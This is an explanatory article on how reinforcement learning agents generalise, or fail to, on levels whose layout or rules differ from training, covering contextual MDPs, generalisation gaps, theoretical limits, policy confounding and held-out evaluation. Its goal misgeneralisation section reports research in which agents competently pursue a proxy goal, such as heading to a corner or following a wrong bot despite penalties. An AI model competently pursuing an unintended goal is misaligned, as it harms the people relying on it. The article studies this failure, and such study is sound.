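# How reinforcement learning agents generalise to environments built differently from their training environments

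## What it means for an environment to differ in structure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. Such agents have mastered board games, video games and some kinds of robot control, often by practising in a single environment or a narrow set of them. Their skill often does not carry over to an environment with a different layout or different rules.

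Suppose an agent has trained on thousands of mazes, all with the exit at the end of a right-hand corridor, and now gets out nearly every time. It then enters a maze whose exit is on the left. If it learned to head for the exit, it turns left, but if it learned to keep right, it walks into a dead end. Nobody could tell from its training scores which habit it had learned, because both earned the same reward in every training maze.

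### States, actions and rewards

At each step the agent is in some state (where it stands, where the walls and the exit are) and picks an action, such as one step north. The action leads to a new state and yields a reward, perhaps 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks the actions, and in current work it is usually a neural network. One attempt at the maze is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many versions of this setup multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.

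The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues define it in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) as a tuple $(S, A, R, T, p)$, where $S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ is the set of possible actions, $R$ is the reward function, $T(s'|s,a)$ is the transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and $p$ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Often the agent cannot see the whole state. In RandomMazes, a test environment from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), a maze can be 25 cells across, but the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch around it. The process is then partially observable. The policy receives an observation, which is a function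 $\phi$ of the state, and may need to remember earlier observations.

This definition doesn't mention a second environment, and for years researchers trained an agent on an Atari game and reported its score on the same game. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) recall that an agent could score well on such a test without responding to the game. Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good fixed sequence of actions and ignores the state of the game, at one time beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Researchers responded by adding randomness at test time, for example by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. This defeats Brute but is much less effective at exposing a neural network that has memorised its levels. When Zhang and colleagues trained agents on only ten mazes, the agents kept their high scores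 on those mazes under the added randomness but did badly on new ones. In 2025, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues still described identical training and test environments as typical in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They argued that this practice hides shortcuts, which are strategies that work only as long as some regularity of the training environment holds.

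### A family of levels

A contextual Markov decision process describes many levels at once, which makes it possible to study how an agent performs in, say, a maze it has never seen. It adds a context $c$ that determines which level the agent faces. A level is one concrete instance of the environment, such as a maze, a game map or a stretch of road. The context can be a random seed that a program turns into a maze, or a list of explicit parameters. The examples in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) include gravity, motor torque and wall placement. The available actions are the same in every level, but the starting states, transitions, rewards and observations may all depend on $c$. In the standard version, the context stays fixed throughout an episode.

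A test of generalisation needs two sets of contexts, $C_{train}$ for training the agent and $C_{test}$ for testing it. If the agent gets no further training on the test contexts, the test measures zero-shot generalisation.

How well an agent can generalise depends partly on whether it can see the context. Biedenkapp gives an example in which context and action are each 0 or 1 and the agent earns a reward of 1 only when they differ. An agent trained only on context 0 learns to always choose 1, which earns the full reward there but nothing on context 1. If the agent trains on both contexts equally often without seeing which one it is in, no fixed choice earns more than one half on average. Part of the failure on new levels can therefore come from missing information, which no learning method could make up for. The maze agent has a milder form of this problem if it sees only its immediate surroundings.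 Trying the right-hand corridor first is then a sensible guess, and the failure is staying there when the exit turns out to be somewhere else.

The usual measure of how much performance the agent loses is the generalisation gap:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, C_{train}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, C_{test})$$

Here $\mathbf{R}(\pi, C)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ over the levels in $C$. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for getting out of a maze and 0 otherwise, the average return is the share of mazes it solves. An agent that solves 95% of its training mazes and 60% of the test mazes has a gap of 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

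A small gap between training and test scores doesn't always mean that an agent performs well in new environments. A policy that moves at random might find the exit in a tenth of both the training and test mazes. Its gap is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 because it has learned nothing that could fail to transfer. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Procgen suite of program-generated arcade games, reports that in some games the gap is small only because both scores are poor. The gap also shrinks if the test levels are easier than the training levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at test return first and using the gap as a supplement, which seems right. An agent that scores 0.55 on both sets has no gap, but it would do worse in a new maze than the agent that scores 0.95 in training and 0.60 in testing.

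### What can change between levels

Each part of the decision process can differ between training and test.

| Change | Part of the model | Example in the maze | Structural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Observation function $\phi$ | Grey walls turn blue | No |
| Dynamics | Transition function $T$ | Doors that used to open now need a key | Yes, the rules differ |
| Layout | Starting state, or $T$ | Corridors run differently; the exit is on the left | Yes |
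| Goal | Reward function $R$ | Collecting coins now pays and the exit does not | Yes, the rules differ |

A structural shift is a difference in layout or rules. Repainting the walls of a maze changes its appearance but not the route to the exit. This can still cause a policy that works from pixels to fail, but the failure suggests a problem with the agent's vision more than with its ability to solve mazes.

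Moving the exit is a change in layout, because the reward rule is still 1 for reaching the exit. Kirk and colleagues point out that if the rule itself changes, the agent needs some sign of what is now rewarded, since otherwise no single policy could do well on all the levels. Of the 55 test environments in their survey, 42 vary the state (which includes layout), 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics.

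The borders between these categories depend partly on how the state is defined. A new maze is a new starting state if the state includes a map of the walls, but a new transition function if the state is only the agent's position, because a step north from the same cell now hits a wall. Classifications therefore treat layout differently. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups state and layout together as one of four commonly distinguished forms, whereas *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a single step of interaction into five components and has no separate entry for layout. Changes also occur together. When a driving policy is used in a new city, the junctions change along with the buildings and light, so it is not possible to tell from a drop in its score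 which change was responsible.

### New levels of the same kind, and of another kind

A level can be new to the agent and still come from the same distribution as its training levels. If the exit was on the right in every training maze, an agent may have learned simply to keep right. It will still solve a thousand new mazes from the same program with the exit on the right, which are in-distribution test levels. Mazes from a different process that can put the exit anywhere are out-of-distribution, and only these can reveal that the agent relies on the exit being on the right.

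Cobbe and colleagues drew the training and test levels of their platform game CoinRun from the same distribution, so that the gap between training and test performance would measure overfitting to particular levels. It measures that well, but the coin was at the far right of every level in both sets, so the test could not distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that runs right. Later experiments moved the coin to investigate which behaviour agents had learned.

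Out-of-distribution tests also vary in how far they depart from the training environments. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a policy that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Testing it with both at 0.5 combines two values it has seen only separately. Testing it with friction of 1.1 and gravity of 1.5 is harder, because both values fall outside their training ranges. Some researchers make similar distinctions in their tests. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses three sets of contexts, one for training, one for tests within the training range and one for tests beyond it.

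Layouts rarely have a natural order. If mazes are numbered by random seed, for example, maze 7 is not meaningfully between mazes 6 and 8. To say that one maze is further from the training mazes than another, researchers must first choose a feature to compare, such as the size of the maze or the position of the exit.

### Bias in the environment and bias in the learner

Having the exit on the right is an environment bias, which is a regularity in the training levels that lets a simpler strategy than the intended one succeed. This bias is a property of the mazes, so it would be there whatever kind of agent trained on them.

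*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an inductive bias as what allows a learning algorithm to prioritise one solution over another independently of the observed data. Such a bias can come from the design of the network or from a penalty that steers training towards simpler solutions.

"Inductive bias" can refer to either the structure of an environment or the assumptions built into an agent. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term for domain knowledge that designers build into the agent's objective and its interface to the environment. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) conflates the two by describing the constraints of an environment and task as enabling an inductive bias in the learner.

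Zhang and colleagues compared two networks in mazes containing objects that gave positive or negative reward. The convolutional network applied the same small filters across the whole image, so it tended to treat an object the same way wherever it appeared. The densely connected network had no such tendency. In the ordinary mazes, an object's reward did not depend on its position, so the convolutional design suited the task. After training on 1,000 mazes, both networks earned the maximum reward of 2.1 on those mazes. On new mazes, the convolutional network averaged 2.0 and the dense one 1.6.

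The researchers then removed the regularity by flipping the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes with probability one half, so that nothing learned there could help on the unchanged test mazes. Both networks still averaged 2.0 in training by memorising the mazes, but fell slightly below zero on the test. The convolutional network's inductive bias had helped only when the mazes matched it.

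Likewise, an agent fails in the maze with the left-hand exit only if "keep right" worked well enough in the training mazes and the agent learned that rule instead of "find the exit".

It is hard to predict which solution a learner will settle on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over a hundred agents on mazes with coloured shapes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* may explain some of the disagreement. It reports more than 1,000 training runs in a simplified version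 of the yellow-line maze and concludes that the agents detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, that the choice of channel is arbitrary, and that retraining with a different random seed can change the preference. A general rule such as "these networks prefer colour" therefore seems unsafe.

### Losing competence and keeping it for the wrong goal

In the maze with the exit on the left, the agent might bump into walls and go round in circles, or it might navigate efficiently to the right-hand end and stay there. Its return is 0 in both cases, so the generalisation gap is the same, and only the agent's path distinguishes the two behaviours.

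Langosco and colleagues produced the second kind of failure in a real version of this maze. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. By their formal criterion, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test return is low and the agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is a "device", a policy not optimised for anything.

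*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would enable it to do so. The paper uses "goal" to describe behaviour, without implying any inner representation or desire.

They also show both failures in one agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered skilfully round the obstacles and followed that bot, collecting repeated penalties even though it could observe them. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have finished with a score of 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made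 its result worse.

The two failures can also call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of what earns reward. Improving its model of the world should help it make fewer mistakes, but if its model of reward is wrong, the same improvement can make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

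## Theory: why success in training does not settle behaviour elsewhere

### No guarantee without an assumption

An agent can fail on a new level because it loses its competence or because it competently pursues the wrong goal, and no learning method can rule out failure for every family of levels. A policy that solves all its training mazes may still fail in a new one, because whichever way it turns at the first junction, someone could have built a maze that looks identical up to that point and has its exit the other way. Kirk and colleagues make this argument for contextual Markov decision processes in general. They write that a formal guarantee of generalisation is almost certainly impossible if nothing links the training contexts to the test contexts. They do not prove this, but they think it is easy to see how to design cases where generalisation is hopeless. They also suspect that a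 method which improves generalisation in some settings could harm it in others.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, prove that success in training does not guarantee success in testing even when both sets of levels come from the same distribution. As in Biedenkapp's example of an unseen context, their levels demand opposite actions. One maze might reward only going left and another only going right. However many levels the agent trains on, any policy it brings to the test must then fall short of the best policy for each level by at least a fixed amount on average. In some families of levels, this average shortfall is at least 0.5 out of a maximum reward of 1.

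A common source of levels does buy a guarantee about averages. Ye and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ near-optimal in expectation if

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[V_M^{\pi^*}-V_M^{\pi}\right]\le\epsilon$$

Here $V_M^{\pi}$ is the expected return of $\pi$ on level $M$, and $\pi^*$ is the single policy with the highest average return over all levels. Their algorithm finds such a policy from about $(\log N)/\epsilon^2$ training levels, up to a constant factor, where $N$ is the number of meaningfully different policies the learner can choose from. Halving the permitted shortfall $\epsilon$ therefore quadruples the number of levels. If a policy assigns one of four moves to each of 100 cells, there are $4^{100}$ policies, so $\log N$ is about 139 and a shortfall of 0.1 requires roughly 14,000 levels, ignoring the constant factor.

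A policy can have the best average performance and still fail on many levels. If left-paying and right-paying mazes are equally common, always going left is optimal in expectation but fails in half of them. A policy can also ignore a rare kind of level with little effect on its average, which is one reason some training methods aim to reduce worst-case regret instead.

An agent that is allowed to practise on the test level can find out which level it is in, so earlier training may help less than one would expect. Ye and colleagues describe a family of levels in which, once practice goes on long enough, even exact knowledge of the level distribution cannot reduce total regret below a sixteenth of what an algorithm without that knowledge incurs. The reduction can be larger when practice is short.

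### Assumptions about how the levels are built

Other assumptions concern the structure of the levels. In a block Markov decision process, a small set of hidden states generates a much larger set of observations. For example, thousands of camera images might show the same position in a maze. Kirk and colleagues cite work in which, under this assumption, the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of hidden states, not the number of observations. They also cite work in which a learner uses the assumption to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. This helps when the maze's walls are repainted, but moving the exit changes the hidden state, so the block assumption alone gives no reason to expect success in that case.

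A factored Markov decision process splits the state into parts, and each part's next value depends on only a few parts of the current state. Whether a door opens may depend on the agent's position and on whether it has the key, but not on the furniture in the next room. A learner that exploits this structure can ignore the furniture when predicting whether the door will open, so it needs less experience. In principle, it could also cope with new combinations of familiar parts. Kirk and colleagues think assuming this structure is promising for that reason, but the early multi-environment example they mention does not directly address zero-shot transfer.

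*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes that rewards and transitions change gradually with the context. A linear approximation around one training context can then predict what would happen in nearby contexts, and the agent can train on those predictions as extra data. This method suits contexts that differ in friction or gravity. It is much harder to apply to differences in layout, since moving one wall can turn the shortest route into a dead end.

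A more general hope is that an agent will cope as long as the new levels are similar enough to the old ones. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, examined a standard way to measure similarity. Compare two levels at the same state and action, and let $\xi_r$ be the largest difference in reward and $\xi_{t}$ the largest difference in the probabilities of what happens next. Over an episode of $H$ steps, with total reward between 0 and 1, any policy's returns on the two levels differ by at most

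$$H(\xi_r+\xi_{t})$$

This result, known as the simulation lemma, makes generalisation trivial when the differences are tiny. In an episode of 100 steps, changing each reward by 0.0001 moves the return by at most 0.01.

Once the differences reach about $1/H$, the bound is as large as the whole return and therefore uninformative. Malik and colleagues show that the difficulty is real, not just a weakness of the lemma. They construct levels with the same deterministic transitions and with rewards that differ by about $1/H$, where one route from the start is optimal in every level. Each level is easy to solve alone, but finding a policy that does well across the family can take on the order of $\min(|A|^H, 2^d)$ queries to the levels, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of dimensions used to describe states and actions. With four actions, 20 steps and 40 dimensions, that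 is about a trillion queries. The levels form a tree in which every sequence of actions is its own branch, and small differences in reward are enough to hide the shared route.

Learning becomes efficient if the levels share a policy that is nearly optimal from every state, not only from the start. This is a stronger condition, because levels with the same best route from the start can still require different actions once the agent leaves that route. When the condition holds, an algorithm can choose actions one step at a time by trying each action on a sample of levels, averaging the estimated values and keeping the best. Malik and colleagues prove this only for levels with identical, deterministic transitions, so the result covers levels whose rewards differ but not levels whose walls differ.

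### Not knowing which level this is

An agent that sees all of its surroundings can still be uncertain about how they work, because a finite set of training levels is consistent with many ideas about how a new level behaves. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh et al., 2021) argues that this uncertainty makes even a fully visible task act like a partially observable one. The paper calls the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and POMDP for partially observable Markov decision process). Each episode starts with a level drawn from these possibilities, weighted by how plausible the training experience makes it, and the agent does not know which one was drawn. If the learner starts from the right prior beliefs, a policy's expected return in this process equals its expected return at test time.

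Suppose each level has two doors, only one of which opens. In the training levels, the agent has learned to identify that door from a pattern on the wall. It opens the door on its first try and receives a reward of 1 for success, minus 0.1 for the try. Then it meets a pattern it has never seen, and its experience supports only a 0.6 probability that the left door is the one that opens. It has ten tries, each of which reduces its reward by 0.1.

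| Policy on the new level | Return if the left door opens | Return if the right door opens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try left | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.14 |
| Try left, then right | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Toss a fair coin before each try | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (−1.0) = 0.14, and the second is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. Always trying left is the best possible behaviour in 60% of such levels, but on average it does far worse than tossing a coin.

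Training did not favour the better policy. The agent never encountered a door that stayed shut, so an agent that would switch doors and an agent that would push at the same door ten times both scored 0.9 on every training level. If the corridor looks the same before and after a failed try, switching also requires memory, and a policy without memory can avoid getting stuck only by acting at random some of the time.

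If the agent has only one try instead, left earns 0.5 on average and right earns 0.3, so the agent should pick the more likely door whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.99. Ordinary image classification is like this, which is why Ghosh and colleagues think supervised learning can often generalise without tracking uncertainty. They contrast it with a game in which the agent may guess an image's label again after a wrong answer, where it helps to eliminate labels. They also propose a method called LEEP, which trains several policies on different samples of the training levels and combines them so that the agent hedges where the policies disagree. LEEP generalised better than existing methods on the Procgen games.

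This argument is limited for structural shifts because an agent can hedge only against possibilities to which it gives some weight. If every training maze had its exit on the right, an agent might treat that position as settled, and neither memory nor randomness would then send it left until its first plan had failed. The epistemic POMDP describes how an agent should act under uncertainty, but someone still has to supply sensible prior beliefs, and nobody can compute the exact range of plausible levels for a large neural network.

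A learner can also lose information about which level it is in before it is tested. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn only from recorded experience, without acting themselves. They prove that if the recordings come from several levels and carry no labels, the learner cannot distinguish them from recordings of one "average" level. Their example has two levels and three actions. The recordings show the top action earning 1 in one level and the bottom action earning 1 in the other, because whoever collected the data already played well. The middle action appears rarely, and earns 0 when it does. In the pooled recordings, the top and bottom actions look as though they always earn 1, so the learner chooses between them. That choice averages 0 over the two real levels, while the middle action averages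 0.5.

Wang and colleagues offer this as a reason why such methods sometimes generalise worse than imitating the recorded behaviour. They also prove guarantees for two algorithms that keep the levels separate and assign low values to actions that the data barely cover. One part of the shortfall shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number $n$ of training levels, and the other depends on how well the recordings cover what a good policy would do. Collecting more episodes from the same levels does not reduce the first part.

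### Correlations that the agent creates

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe a shortcut that comes from the agent's own behaviour rather than the choice of levels, so it can arise even with a single level. They call this policy confounding. Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze, a small grid in which the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and must then travel right to the goal of the same colour. The reward is 1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location, and its network also receives past observations, so it can use the signal later.

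Suau and colleagues describe what the network needs to keep in terms of state representations. A state representation is a selection of the available variables, such as location alone, or location and signal. It is Markov if it is enough to predict rewards and its own next value for every state and action. In the T-Maze, the smallest Markov representation contains the starting signal and the current location. Without the signal, an agent next to a goal cannot predict the reward there.

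Now suppose the agent has learned the optimal policy. It always moves up and follows the upper path after a green signal, and always moves down and follows the lower path after a purple one. If it is on the upper path, the signal must have been green. Location alone therefore predicts every reward, but only for the states that this policy visits and the actions it takes there. Suau and colleagues call such a representation $\pi$-Markov, meaning Markov relative to the policy $\pi$. After the first step, a network can discard the signal without losing any reward under this policy.

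They borrow a notation from causal inference to express what has gone wrong. Write $\Phi(s)$ for the representation of state $s$. The policy confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same mismatch affects the next state. The left side is the reward in the situations that the policy actually reaches. The "do" on the right means setting the variables by intervention, and allowing every state that shares those values. Under the settled policy, arriving at the green goal always pays 1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If someone places the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward may be 1 or −1.

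To test this, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from either path to the other. They trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method that learns only from episodes played by the current policy. At first the agents improved both with and without ice. Once they had settled on their preferred paths, their returns fell on the icy version but stayed high on the original. The researchers also fed the trained network the same observations with the signal's colour swapped. After 10,000 training steps, the swap strongly affected the action near the end of the upper path, which showed that the network had learned to use the signal near the goals. By 100,000 steps the network had stopped using it there, though the swap still affected the action at the start.

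A new trajectory can cause this failure even when the layout stays the same. The ice briefly changes the rules, but the resulting path was possible in the original maze, and an agent that still used the signal would have recovered. Suau and colleagues call this ability to recover out-of-trajectory generalisation. They illustrate it with an imaginary office robot that fetches coffee by a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When someone blocks the corridor, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and returns with a photocopy instead of coffee.

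The effect can also occur without memory. In a second grid, called Diversion, the agent sees its row and column at every step, but its preferred route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore the row and fails when an obstacle sends it to the bottom one. Agents can similarly come to rely on other variables in place of the right ones, including a timer that tracks progress through the episode. In the cheese maze, researchers built the correlation into the levels by always placing the cheese in the corner. Here the agent produces the correlation by playing well, so inspecting the environment beforehand would not reveal it.

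### Remedies for policy confounding

The remedies that Suau and colleagues tried all widen the range of trajectories in the training data. DQN (deep Q-network) is an off-policy method, so it can learn from experience gathered under older policies, and it stores that experience in a replay buffer. With a buffer of 100,000 steps, DQN agents did well on both the original and altered versions of all three test grids. When the researchers cut the buffer to the latest 10,000 steps in the Frozen T-Maze, nearly all the stored experience came from the settled policy, and performance on ice declined. Performance recovered when the agents kept choosing a random action 10% of the time.

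For PPO, Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones during training. This prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze but not in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must collect a key before opening a door. In training the agent always starts near the key, so being close to the door implies having it. The test starts the agent at the door without the key, a situation that random actions in training rarely produce. Too much noise also changes which policy is best, and a real machine may not be free to explore. The researchers say they have no complete solution.

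Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found another influence in a standard ingredient of training. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the probability of an action according to a score. The simplest score is the action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Most implementations use the advantage, which subtracts $V(s)$, the average value of being there, in order to make learning less noisy. Suau proves that when the network sees only a representation $\Phi(s)$, the advantage equals

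$$A(s,a)=\left(1-P^{\pi}(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\right)\left(Q(s,a)-\tilde{Q}\right)$$

where $\tilde{Q}$ is the average value of the other state-action pairs that the representation cannot tell apart from this one. The first factor is small for common pairs and close to 1 for rare ones. Familiar successes therefore have less influence on the update, and rare cases that contradict the habit have more.

Suau worked this out for a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key, assuming its network uses only the agent's location. The values below are for moving right from the cell beside the door.

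| Probability of the best action at each step | Probability of having the key there | Advantage with the key | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In every row, the action value is 1 with the key and 0 without it. An agent that trains on action values keeps reinforcing "move right at the door" each time it succeeds, and failures don't correct it, because a value of 0 produces no update. Once an agent that trains on advantages succeeds almost every time, it gets almost no reinforcement from another success but a strong correction from a rare failure.

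In experiments on the same three grids, with ten random seeds each, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions, while those trained on action values did poorly in the altered ones. PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the earlier experiments. Suau's explanation is that most implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the helpful differences in scale. Switching off the rescaling restored performance in the altered Key2Door, which supports this explanation. Larger batches also helped agents trained on action values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

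It is not entirely clear how the benefit arises. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages kept following several paths, while the others settled on one path for each colour. Training on advantages may have preserved the signal's influence directly, or it may have kept the paths varied enough that location never became a reliable substitute for the signal. Suau makes no claim about larger environments. The theorem also requires value estimates that come at least partly from actual returns, because a value network might ignore the same information as the policy.

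### Guarantees that use symmetry or formal rules

More varied experience from the same levels also appears in a later theory of generalisation to new ones. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, study policy distillation, in which a fresh network learns to copy a trained agent. They assume that new levels are transformed versions of the training levels, for example rotations, and that the best action is unchanged by the transformation. For an average of $N$ copies, they prove that the shortfall on test levels is, with high probability, at most

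$$K\left(\kappa C_1+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ measures how large a gap the training transformations leave in the full set, and $K$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the task, the network and the data. Covering more rotations reduces the first term, and averaging more copies reduces the second.

One test of this used a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target from different positions around a circle. All the copies of the agent scored about 1.17 in training, but their scores on new positions depended on how many positions they had trained on. A single copy scored 0.39 on new positions after training on two, 0.78 after four and 1.11 after eight. With four training positions, averaging 100 copies raised the score on new positions from 0.78 to 0.98.

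In a harder version, the arm's starting pose varied along with its position. Adding episodes from random poses, without adding any new positions, raised the test score from 0.39 to 0.49, but most of the gap to the training score of over 1.1 remained. The next experiment used Four Rooms, a grid world that lacks the symmetry the proof requires. The original agent scored 0.92 on training levels and 0.74 on test levels. An average of ten copies, trained on more varied states from the same levels, did significantly better on the test levels and needed only about 12% more steps of experience.

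Stronger guarantees are possible where the rules of a domain can be written down exactly. In classical planning, which deals with problems such as stacking blocks according to fixed rules, researchers have used combinatorial search to find policies that provably solve every instance of a domain, whatever its size. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) studied when reinforcement learning can find such policies. They attribute the failures on their benchmarks mainly to two causes other than the learning algorithm. The graph neural networks they used cannot express some of the distinctions a policy needs, and in some domains no general policy is also optimal. In those domains, rewarding an agent for the shortest solution may steer it away from a policy that would solve every instance.

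### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results show that bad cases exist but give little indication of how common they are. Malik and colleagues built their trees to hide the shared route, and nobody has shown that game levels or road networks resemble them. Suau and colleagues designed their grids to expose policy confounding and leave to other work the question of how common it is in more realistic settings. The positive results are also limited. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that an upper bound like theirs could be too large to be informative, so a smaller bound may not mean a better policy.

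Most of this theory also does not predict which rule a network will learn when several work equally well in training. For example, a bound on average return over mazes like those in training does not distinguish "keep right" from "find the exit". To find out how often agents learn the wrong rule, researchers have to train agents and test them on levels where the two rules lead to different places.

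## Tests on held-out levels

Researchers first decide what may vary between levels, such as the size of a maze or the position of its exit. They train the agent on some levels and hold out the rest. After training, they freeze the policy's weights and run it on the held-out levels. The test score is the policy's average return on those levels. A policy with memory can still adjust during an episode, but it carries nothing over to the next one.

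Kirk and colleagues use the term "evaluation protocol" for a test's choice of training levels, test levels and amount of experience the agent may gather. The same maze game can be used with very different protocols. For example, the test mazes may come from the same program as the training mazes, be larger or have the exit moved.

### Random seeds and controlled factors

The simplest way to split levels is by random seed, with some seeds for training and others for testing. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 55 test environments and found that 21 generate levels from seeds, though many of those also let researchers set some features directly.

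When levels are specified only by a random seed, the only meaningful choice is how many seeds the agent trains on. If it trains on a few hundred, it can memorise them and fail on the rest. If it trains on nearly every seed, testing it on the few held out detects little beyond memorisation. Kirk and colleagues still want this weak test to become the minimum standard in reinforcement learning, because it is better than testing an agent on its own training levels.

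Researchers can instead control the factors that vary between mazes, such as width and the number of locked doors, and so choose how the test mazes relate to the training mazes. For example, an agent might train on mazes 5, 11 or 17 cells wide without locked doors, and on mazes 5 cells wide with up to three locked doors.

| Type of test | Example | What is new to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 13 cells wide, no locked doors | A width between two familiar ones |
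| New combination | 17 cells wide, three locked doors | Two familiar values that never occurred together |
| Extrapolation | 25 cells wide, no locked doors | A width beyond the training range |

Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation to be easiest along a factor with a natural order, such as width, and extrapolation to be hardest along a factor without one, such as the type of monster in a game. Training on a wider range should help even when the test values lie outside it. They see no reason to expect an ordinary learned policy to handle entirely unseen values correctly, and think that doing so will require prior knowledge, a strong inductive bias or some way to adapt during the test.

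Agents cannot interpolate between the values of some factors. For example, some environments in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* have a switch that reverses the effect of the agent's actions. There is no setting between normal and reversed controls, so practice with one helps an agent little with the other.

Kirk and colleagues object to purely random generation mainly because it makes the cause of a failure hard to identify. A new seed might produce a maze that is larger, has more dead ends and puts the exit further away. If the agent fails, the researchers can't tell which of these changes was responsible unless they label the generated levels by hand or examine how the generator works. They also can't easily check that a test level contains a new combination of features. Held-out towns in driving simulators have the same drawback.

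One proposed compromise is to generate part of each level at random and let researchers control the rest. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, generates its floor plans at random but lets researchers choose the visual features. In MiniHack, researchers can describe a level in a special language and have the program fill in whatever they leave out. This seems the best available design, because controlled factors alone test only the differences that someone thought to include, and random generation adds others. Tests such as the moved-coin version of CoinRun and HackAtari, a set of modified Atari games, go further and deliberately change particular features.

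### How many training levels an agent needs

The best-known early result from a seed-based test is the CoinRun curve, which Cobbe and colleagues published in 2018. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and the coin is the only reward.

Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers ran the experiment five times, drawing new training sets each time, and averaged each final score over 10,000 episodes.

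Agents overfitted substantially when they trained on fewer than 4,000 levels. Even with 16,000, they did noticeably better on their training levels than on new ones. The agent with unlimited training levels, which encountered about two million, did best on the test levels. These numbers surprised the researchers because earlier work on transfer had used far fewer levels.

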